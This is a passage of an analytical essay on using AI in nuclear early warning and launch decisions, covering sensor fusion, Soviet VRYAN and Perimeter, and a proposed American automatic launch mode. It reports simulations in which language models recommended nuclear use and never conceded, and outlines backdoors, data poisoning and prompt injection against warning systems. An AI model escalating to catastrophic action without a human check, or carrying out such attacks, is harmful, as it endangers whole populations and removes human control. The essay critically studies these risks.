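The objection is weaker for some tasks, such as telling a missile from a satellite launch or a patch of sunlight. A model needs examples of each to do this, and many exist. American satellites have recorded test flights, space launches and short-range missiles fired in wars for about fifty years.

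Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack. Such an attack might involve hundreds of missiles launched at once, with decoys, jamming and perhaps nuclear explosions that disturb radar and radio. Engineers can simulate one instead, and DIU counts the ability to generate synthetic data in a company's favour. But a simulation relies on its designers' guesses about how the enemy would fight, and a model that does well on it has learned those guesses, which may be wrong.

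Human officers have never seen a nuclear attack either. Petrov did not need an example to reason that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Scharre replies that people can adapt to new situations, while AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty". That was too sweeping even when he said it, and it is wrong about the best models of late 2026, which have solved famous mathematical problems that no person had solved. A current language model could easily produce Petrov's argument.

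A narrower version of Scharre's warning still holds. Mathematicians can take as long as they need to check a new proof line by line with a computer's help, but nobody can check a new kind of attack warning that way before the missiles land. A fluent but wrong answer is therefore much more dangerous about an attack than about a proof. The software that sorts missile tracks is also likely to be a small specialised program rather than a leading general model. Even a general model that had to answer in two seconds could do little of the long reasoning behind its best results.

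Scharre also worried that the system's peacetime record could mislead crews. A model might be right about test flights and satellites for years, and crews would learn to trust it. A crisis would then bring conditions it had never encountered. Even decades of correct answers in easy cases would be poor evidence of its accuracy in those conditions, but crews might still trust it.

### One model reading two sensors

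Software that combines satellite and radar data can find matches that a person would miss. For example, it may connect a faint radar echo with a plume that a satellite detected ten minutes earlier, and so confirm a real attack sooner. But a second report is worth less if it isn't independent of the first, as the example with two alarms showed.

If one AI model reads both satellite and radar data, the radar can stop being an independent check without anyone noticing. Suppose the satellites wrongly report a launch, and a radar then picks up a faint echo. A radar operator who didn't know about the satellite report would dismiss the echo as noise. The model has already processed that report, so it rates the echo as a probable warhead. That inference is reasonable, because a faint echo is more likely to be a warhead after a launch. But if the screen then shows "confirmed by radar", the president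 counts the satellite report twice and believes that two sensors independently agree.

If the same model interprets both sensors, an error in its training data, a bad software update or a successful hack can also distort both readings at once. Existing systems already carry some of this risk, as the computer faults of 1979 and 1980 showed. AI would make such a fault harder to find, because nobody can trace a large model's output to a single faulty part, like the chip behind the June 1980 fault.

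Hays recommends keeping separate confirmation by independent sensors and putting resilience ahead of speed. In practice, one program could assess the satellite data and another the radar data, with different developers and different training data. Each would have to record its assessment before receiving the other's. A third program could combine everything into one picture, as long as nobody counted that picture as a further confirmation. DIU already requires each output to show which data it came from, which would help officers check the data behind the combined picture. Separate assessments would matter more, but DIU does not ask for them.

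### VRYAN and the problem of intent

A warning system can detect a rising rocket without revealing its owners' intentions. Analysts judge those from politics, troop movements and intelligence reports, and the Soviet Union once tried to put such evidence into a computer.

When Petrov's alarm came, the KGB was already watching for preparations for a nuclear strike. It called this effort Operation RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study written for the CIA, describes the wider Soviet intelligence alert that included the operation. The National Security Archive has published speeches from 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, explained to his officers why the operation was needed.

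A computer program called VRYAN ran alongside the human effort. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates it to 1979. According to a declassified report by PFIAB, a board that advised the US president on intelligence, the program was supposed to measure the balance of power objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that it might have to consider striking first. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted elements. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reports the board's judgment that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the program during the war scare.

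Only the program's arithmetic could be objective, because people had to choose the 40,000 elements and decide how much each one counted. KGB officers abroad had orders to look for preparations for an attack, and a search like that turns up many suspicious facts and few reassuring ones. If frightened analysts give the suspicious facts a heavy weight, the resulting number reflects their fear but looks like independent evidence. Nobody could correct the weights against experience, because no surprise attack had ever happened.

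How far VRYAN influenced Soviet leaders is uncertain. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* puts the peak of Soviet fears between 1982 and 1984 and notes that historians still dispute whether Western actions justified them. Some leaders may not have been afraid at all. Documents from the National Security Archive suggest they were "rattling their pots and pans", partly to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe. Even so, VRYAN appeared to confirm Soviet fears, which must have made it harder for sceptics in Moscow to object.

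A modern language model can read the reports instead of adding up weighted elements, and it can explain its conclusion in words. But it still depends on which reports people collect, and there are no past nuclear attacks to check its estimates against. In a war, a model given years of reports from an intelligence agency that feared an attack might well restate that fear more persuasively.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how an estimate of intent can fail. In its experiment, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises and had to forecast their opponent's next move each turn. The forecasts were generally good in games without a deadline but sometimes failed badly when a deadline led an opponent to change its behaviour. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered a nuclear campaign, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash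 had forecast a conventional attack. In another, Gemini identified the possibility that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but still forecast only a threat.

People make the same mistake, and newer models may forecast better. But a surprise attack is by definition a break with past behaviour, so a good record in quiet years is weak evidence for trusting a forecast in a crisis. Forecasting an attack is a much poorer use of AI than sorting missile tracks, because engineers can check whether tracks were sorted correctly.

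### Spoofing and hacking

An enemy may try to corrupt the assessment. *Spoofing* means giving a sensor false signals, such as fake radar echoes, while hacking changes the software or stored data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists further attacks that work only on AI. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes the model fail whenever the pattern appears. An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes that cause a model to misclassify it. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

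Prompt injection could not affect a program that processes only radar data. But DIU also wants its system to use intelligence reports, which may quote messages or documents that an enemy wrote. Each new kind of input that makes the system better informed also gives an attacker another way to manipulate it.

An attacker would most obviously want to hide a real attack. Faking one is riskier, because the state that seems to be attacking would suffer the retaliation, but a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would not face that risk. Hays imagines a crisis between NATO and Russia that follows months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data. Poisoning is especially worrying because the damage happens long before the crisis and may not show up in ordinary tests.

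By late 2026 the best AI models could find unknown flaws in software and break into well-protected test networks without human help. A few years earlier, only a small number of specialists could do this. Nuclear warning systems are probably much harder to reach than a company's network, but more attackers now have the skill to try. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, but they may not fix them all in time in a system with more than 200 parts.

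Keeping AI out would not remove the danger of hacking, because the United States is replacing its old analogue equipment with digital networks anyway, and Hays notes that this creates new weaknesses. The threat of hacking is a good reason to keep a simple route from the sensors to the officers that no AI model can alter, but it is not a decisive argument against AI.

### What language models recommend

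Most experiments on AI and nuclear war concern the last task, recommending a response. They do not test whether a model can tell a missile from a reflection, so they are weak evidence for or against using AI in detection. They still matter because the tasks may merge. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine the warning data and then suggest responses within moments, while people keep the final decision.

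The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight language models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

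Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, but the models recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the model. On average they did so in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officers could run a model many times and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

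Payne's simulated crises turned out far more violently:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements. No model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing.

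Repetition explains part of the difference from the benchmark, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The actual rates were two to three times higher, so the set-up must have mattered too. Payne's models played against a hostile opponent in a contest that one side would win, whereas the benchmark asked for a single piece of advice.

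The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to short warnings. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. The deadlines were also set in turns (12 or 20) rather than minutes. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that software would be more reliable under time pressure than a president who might panic.

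Neither study compared the models with people given the same task. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. The benchmark paper does not support using language models to make nuclear decisions, and its results give no reason to want recommendations from a warning system. A program can assess reports of an attack without being given a list of possible strikes.

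### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of the AI would compare trained crews using it with equally trained crews working without it, on the same reports and with the same deadlines. A company can easily show that its model classifies recorded missile launches faster than an analyst, but that doesn't test how well crews perform with it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, while also simulating attacks on the system. Repeating every question, as Jensen and colleagues did, would also help.

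| What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Replay old sensor records that the model has never learned from |
| Missed attacks | Use simulated attacks from a team that did not design the training data |
| Shared errors | Corrupt the satellite data and see whether the model's reading of sound radar data changes |
| Resistance to hacking | Let a hostile team spoof sensors and plant backdoors |
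| Human checking | Give crews some wrong assessments and count how many they catch |
| Time gained | Count the minutes left to the leader after the crew has reached a correct assessment |

Even a perfect score would prove less than it seems. Suppose a government wants to be sure that the system will wrongly confirm an attack less than once in a hundred years. If such errors happen at random once a century, the chance of seeing none in N years is

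e^(−N/100)

This falls to 5 per cent only when N reaches about 300, so the testers would need about 300 years of records without an error to be 95 per cent confident. American satellites have been collecting data for about fifty years. At that confidence, a flawless replay of their data could rule out only errors more frequent than about one every 17 years.

Human crews could not pass that test either, and nobody required them to in 1979. It is more realistic to compare crews that use AI with crews that don't, because testers can invent hundreds of false alarms and count how many each group catches. If the crews with AI catch fewer, or catch the same number but take longer, the system should not be used in the warning centre, however well it classifies missiles by itself.

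## Should a machine ever be able to launch?

Software that assesses a warning still leaves the launch to people. Some strategists would automate the launch as well, because a computer may have time to respond to a weapon that arrives too quickly for a president to do so. The known system closest to automatic nuclear launch is Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" by Western writers. Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s and tested it in 1984.

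### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could still retaliate after a decapitation strike. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that fear of such a strike took hold in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

The best-known description comes from a 2009 article in Wired by the journalist Nicholas Thompson. A blog post, Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), quotes its account of the first steps, and a radio hobbyists' wiki, HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, covers the later ones. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described how the launch order reaches the missiles, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Together they give this sequence:

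1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it lies "semi-dormant".
2. Instruments that measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they register one, the system tests the communication lines to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military. If the lines work and no further sign of attack follows for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably still alive.
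4. If the lines are dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters then take off and fly over the missile fields. For about 30 minutes they broadcast orders that fire the nuclear missiles directly, without the local crews.

Soviet forces tested the last step on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which launched a transmitter rocket from Kapustin Yar. The rocket relayed the launch order from space to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which were fired 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable to them.

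Thompson and Blair differ on how much the officers in the bunker decide. In Thompson's account, they receive the authority to launch, so they could presumably decline to use it. According to Blair, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. The General Staff makes the real decision beforehand, when it sends the radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. In either version, the officers would have little evidence of their own. They would know that instruments had registered explosions and that Moscow was not answering. An officer who doubted the reading could do little except wait for the line to come back.

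Perimeter very probably still exists. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to keep it on constant alert, although the experts in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) said only that it could still exist. The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, described the system as improved and functioning. Sergei Karakayev, who later held the same post, has also said that it is on alert. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin told officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", but he was speaking of such systems in general.

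Outsiders do not know what Russia has changed since the 1980s, what the bunker crew is now allowed to decide, or whether anyone has ever switched the system on in a real crisis. "On alert" may mean only that a crew is in place and could activate the system.

### Did it make Soviet leaders more patient?

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken launch less likely. Thompson (2009) explains that Soviet planners expected a Pershing II to hit 10 to 15 minutes after radar first detected it. A leader with an ambiguous warning had to choose between firing on weak evidence and perhaps dying before he could fire. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, retaliation would follow without him. According to a passage from Wired in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, one of Thompson's sources said the purpose was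 "to cool down all these hotheads".

This argument depends on the second step in the sequence, which prevents Perimeter from ordering a launch until instruments on the ground detect a nuclear explosion. A false satellite report like Petrov's therefore could not set it off. The argument also helps explain why Moscow kept the system secret. Perimeter could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders.

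There is little evidence that Perimeter worked this way. The claim comes from former insiders, and no public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader using the system to wait out an alarm. Yeltsin did wait in 1995, but nobody has shown that Perimeter was a reason. The system also protected only the launch order. An American strike could still destroy missiles in their silos, so commanders who wanted to use those missiles before losing them still had a motive to launch on warning.

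Perimeter could also start a war by mistake. A RAND paper lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to accidental nuclear war, alongside a false alarm in the warning system and the escalation of a conventional war. Perimeter would have to be switched on already, its instruments would have to register an explosion, and the communication lines would have to be dead. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a third country's missile, would trigger the instruments and might also cut the lines, which makes this combination less unlikely than it sounds. The instruments could not identify who was responsible, and the retaliation might be aimed at the United States. Only the officers in the bunker could then prevent it, if the system allows them to.

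### The American "dead hand" proposal

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States may need an automated system of its own. They worry that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons will leave the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. One expert they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile would take six minutes from launch to impact.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other solutions first. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to Russia and China, so that those countries had equally short warnings and a reason to negotiate. They find serious drawbacks in all three. In their fourth option, the president decides in advance how to respond to different attacks,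 and AI detects the attack, selects the matching response and directs the forces. They admit that AI has failed often, and write that the choice among the options is not their primary concern.

In their restatement, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) explain how the system would work. After the election, the president and advisers would go through possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up detection and show the president the pre-selected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a severe crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

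The preparation is a good idea. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so a president might face this decision without having practised it. But the manual mode provides all the benefit of this preparation.

The automatic mode is harder to defend. Lowther and McGiffin say it would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, but different events would trigger it.

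| | Perimeter | American proposal, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who switches it on | A high official, in a crisis | The president, in a crisis |
| What sets it off | A nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leaders | Detection of incoming weapons |
| Last human check | Officers in a bunker, perhaps | None, unless the algorithms disagree |
| Effect of a false missile warning | None | Possible launch |
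| Could it save the silo missiles? | No | Perhaps |

The American system would amount to launch on warning without the president. Perimeter's defenders say it let leaders wait for proof of an attack, but the American system would act before there was any.

Radar would confirm a recognised orbital weapon about 15 minutes into a 20-minute flight, and the silo missiles need five minutes to leave. That leaves no time for a president to decide, but a machine could just empty the silos in time if it sent the order instantly and bypassed the launch crews. The United States could then launch up to 400 missiles that it would otherwise risk losing.

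### The case against it

In his reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien first disputes that the new weapons change much. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, cannot reach an air base in Nebraska. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers less than 600 km in six minutes, so the ship or aircraft that fired it would have to come close to the American coast.

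O'Brien also says that gliders give leaders more time because they are slower than ICBMs over long distances. That is doubtful for most routes. In Tracy and Wright's modelling, the glider still arrived three minutes sooner than an ordinary ICBM at 8,500 km. If the trend continued, the glider would be slower only beyond about 11,000 km. He is right, though, that the loss of time is small.

False alarms are a more serious problem for the proposal. O'Brien argues that an adversary would have strong reasons to feed American sensors misleading data before a crisis, and that in a war it would attack the sensors and the links between them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat all human players at Go, but Go players can see the whole board, whereas a launch system could not count on complete or accurate data. A system cautious enough to allow for that might be no better than the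 people it was meant to replace.

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and to call in a person if they disagree. This would catch some errors of interpretation, but it would not have caught the simulated attack of 1979 if all the algorithms had received the simulation as sensor data. If the algorithms disagreed, the person would have to decide in the few minutes that, according to the proposal, are too short for a human decision.

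Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that cutting a system off from the internet is not enough to protect it from hacking. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack, reached an Iranian nuclear plant that was offline. They also cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some teams had secret access to their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of those teams launched a nuclear attack. So besides possibly tricking an automatic system into firing, an enemy might strike first because it believed it could switch the system off.

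A president who switched to automatic launch would also lose control over the response to unforeseen events. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistani officers could wait to find out what it was. A machine with a list of attacks and responses might have matched it to the most similar attack. Automated systems can also do great damage before anyone can intervene, and nobody could reverse a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market before it recovered.

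Submarines at sea make these risks hard to justify, because they can retaliate even if every silo is lost. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that somebody must still be alive to give the order, but leaders can delegate that authority to officers instead of a machine. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. O'Brien suggests a "letter of last resort", the British practice of sending each missile submarine to sea with sealed instructions from the prime minister. Officers with such authority might misuse it or misjudge the situation. But like Perimeter, these arrangements take effect after an attack, so they create no need to launch on a warning.

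### Do automated threats frighten people more?

A state might also want an automatic system to make its threats more believable. If two countries can destroy each other, a leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may seem to be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The prospect of destruction would not stop a computer from launching unless it had been programmed to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the car.

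They tested the idea with an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Every participant first read a version with a vague warning, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, either on his own decision or through an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

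In the first study, of 800 members of the British public, half read one explicit threat and half read the other. The wording stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for the second study, of about 1,060 people, because a real system might include an override. They used the milder wording again with 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

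| Automated threat compared with Putin deciding | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

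Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The MPs' answers matter most for policy. Puzzlingly, the MPs thought the automated threat no more likely than a non-automated one to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had given in to a machine. They conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". Their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, is less careful and reports without qualification that automated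 threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

Both explicit threats came with a statement that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the launch system was switched on. A real government, though, would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. The scenario also concerns an aggressor who wants to keep others out of a war, so the results do not show that an automatic system would better deter an attack on the United States, which is what Lowther and McGiffin hope it would do.

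Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", because automation could raise the risk of nuclear use. They want governments to prepare for an adversary who is tempted to automate anyway, and suggest international agreements to limit automation.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

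| Who | When | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States | August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress | Defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions |
| China | November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility", and the weapons systems |
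| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement, with oversight by top leaders |

Pakistan has said it supports human control and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The American and Russian statements of 2026 come from national reports to that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, where France also recalled its 2022 promise. In its report, the Trump administration kept Biden's policy in nearly the same words. Congress declared in the defence act that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, which is weaker than a ban.

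In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but its resolutions do not bind states.

Trump, Xi and Putin, who lead the three largest nuclear powers, could have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The full text of their declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but that is not a promise about nuclear weapons.

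### A kept promise and a false alarm

Suppose an AI system wrongly confirms an attack, and a president with four minutes to decide believes it and orders a launch. Biden and Xi's statement would not have prevented this, because a human made the decision. Even Perimeter might satisfy most of these promises, because a person in the bunker gives the final approval, at least in Thompson's account.

The American, British and French wording covers more, since "informing" a decision could include assessing the attack. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and the three governments have not listed these. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit's planned system could support fully automatic alerts about missile threats, and it is unclear whether sending its output to the nuclear warning centres would break the American promise.

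*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states broadly agree that people should keep control but have not clearly defined which actions this covers. One government may mean a human in the loop, and another only a human on the loop.

### Could anyone check?

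Satellite images can show how many silos a state has, but not what the software in a command post is allowed to do. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, manual and automatic mode are settings on the same system. An inspector who found it on manual in the morning could not know whether it was still on manual that afternoon. A thorough inspection would also expose a state's most secret network to a rival looking for ways to attack it.

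Outsiders may also learn little from watching tests. In 1984 American intelligence tracked both missiles in the Perimeter exercise, but Blair had to interview the system's designers and operators to explain the exercise's purpose. The same secrecy hinders a state that wants to frighten others with an automatic system, because it cannot easily prove that the system is switched on.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to automate launch. They cite the Soviet precedent and expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. That is plausible, since a state that fears losing its leaders and most of its missiles in one strike has the same motive the Soviet Union had. The United States gives up little by making the promise because it has submarines.

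Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think promises of human control create a false sense of security. They would prefer governments to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations. Their example is less than 1 in 10 million per year. To estimate the risk, engineers would list each way an accident could begin and multiply the chances that each later safeguard fails.

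To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the warning software reports a non-existent attack once a year. Other equipment fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of these errors, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the president launches in response to 1 in 100 of those the officers miss.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Calculation | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Officers have time to check | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10 million |
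| Hurried officers miss half the errors | 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/100 | 1 in 200,000 |
| No people involved | 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the second row, a government would keep its promise of human control while the risk rose fiftyfold. A limit on the risk itself would reveal the problem, but only if someone could measure that risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the safeguards may fail together. By the rule used earlier for testing warning software, confirming the first figure from experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise to keep a human in the loop is not enough.

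## Can the lost time be won back without handing decisions to machines?

Faster software can give leaders more time, but other remedies can do more. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) hopes AI can "create more time" for nuclear decisions, but on Blair's timeline even an instant assessment would save at most three minutes. Some other remedies lengthen the warning by a similar amount or more. The most effective ones let leaders wait until after the warheads land to decide.

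### Deciding after the explosions

The president has to decide by minute 20 of a 30-minute flight because the silo missiles would have to launch before they are hit. If the United States gave up launch on warning, the president could wait for sensors to report nuclear explosions and then take hours to decide how to respond. Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute analysed, already includes procedures for reporting such explosions.

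Waiting would have exposed every false alarm described earlier, including the 1979 simulation. A president without a deadline could also find out who caused an explosion, which is not evident from the explosion itself.

The argument for waiting is that submarines at sea would survive an attack. Kristensen and his colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 970 warheads on submarine missiles and 400 on silo missiles. If only half of the submarine warheads were at sea during an attack, about 485 would survive, which is more than the total in silos.

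Defenders of the silo missiles consider this view too narrow. An article from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, calls the missiles more important than ever because threats have grown while the American arsenal has become less flexible and less diverse. That supports keeping the missiles. Fetter and colleagues explain the separate argument for being ready to launch them on warning, which is that an attacker then cannot be confident of destroying them on the ground. If Washington gave up the option, Moscow could expect to destroy 400 missiles in one strike. If an attacker also learned to find submarines at sea, the United States might have little left to retaliate with.

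But attacking the silos would use up many warheads even if the missiles inside were not launched early. An attacker would need 800 to aim two at each silo, which allows for failures. That is more than a quarter of Russia's estimated strategic warheads. Strategists call this the "sponge" effect, because the silos absorb warheads that could have hit something else. The worry about submarines is more serious, but a breakthrough in finding them would probably take years to become a usable weapon, and a government could change its policy in that time.

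A president could also privately decide never to launch on warning, while keeping the crews on alert. An attacker would still have to fear an early launch, so deterrence would weaken very little. But Russia and China would see no change, so they would have no reason to relax their own procedures. The next president might also decide differently.

If the United States had fewer missiles in silos, it would have fewer to lose by waiting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Removing Arbitrary Deployment Quotas for Nuclear Force Posture* argues that the figure of 400 is arbitrary. The force was cut from 500 to 450 in the 2000s, mainly to save money. Money may again be a reason for cuts, because the estimated cost of Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025 (Fetter (2026), in *Forced Into the Right Decision*). Much of the increase is for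 silos and other ground works that Minuteman would also have needed.

CSIS doubts that many of China's missiles, on land or at sea, would survive an American first strike, so China would give up far more by waiting. Beijing is instead moving toward faster responses. A recent Chinese government paper quoted by Kimball lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving.

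The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* finds that current reform proposals in Washington aim to prevent an unwise first strike, though it notes that some experts blame the short decision time on the president's sole authority combined with the option to launch on warning. Requiring Congress to approve a first strike may be sensible, but it would add no time once a warning had arrived.

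### Keeping someone alive to decide

A president who is willing to lose the silo missiles may still feel pressure to decide before impact, because he might not survive it. Wright and Fetter list five likely targets for a decapitation strike: the White House, the Pentagon, the command aircraft bases near Washington and Omaha, and Raven Rock, a reserve command post about 100 km from Washington. Five warheads could be enough, or ten to allow for failures.

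Officials could not leave in time with only four to nine minutes of warning, so someone has to move before any alarm. Wright and Fetter suggest sending a presidential successor to a secure place during a severe crisis and briefing that person on prepared responses. The president would have no more warning time, but would have less reason to hurry because an attacker who killed the president could still face retaliation.

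Sending a successor away would cost little because the bunkers and aircraft already exist, but an adversary might take it for preparation to strike first. In the early 1980s, KGB officers had orders to look for such preparations. Doing it regularly in quiet times would make it less alarming in a crisis. The successor must also be able to confirm quickly that the president is dead, or officers might receive orders from two people.

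The alternative is to delegate authority to commanders in advance, as the United States did for decades. This protects against decapitation without moving any politicians, but the risk of unauthorised or mistaken use grows with the number of people who hold the authority. Suppose each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a severe crisis. With ten commanders, the chance that at least one does so is

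1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Governments can reduce this risk by allowing a launch only after confirmed nuclear explosions and a complete loss of contact with the leadership. Locks on the weapons offer less protection when launch authority is delegated, because the commanders must have the codes to open them.

Fetter and colleagues would leave launch decisions to the president or defence minister, even for hypersonic gliders that can threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A protected successor fits the principle of keeping authority at the top better than delegation does, because it gives authority to only one more person, who is a civilian.

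### Satellites in low orbit

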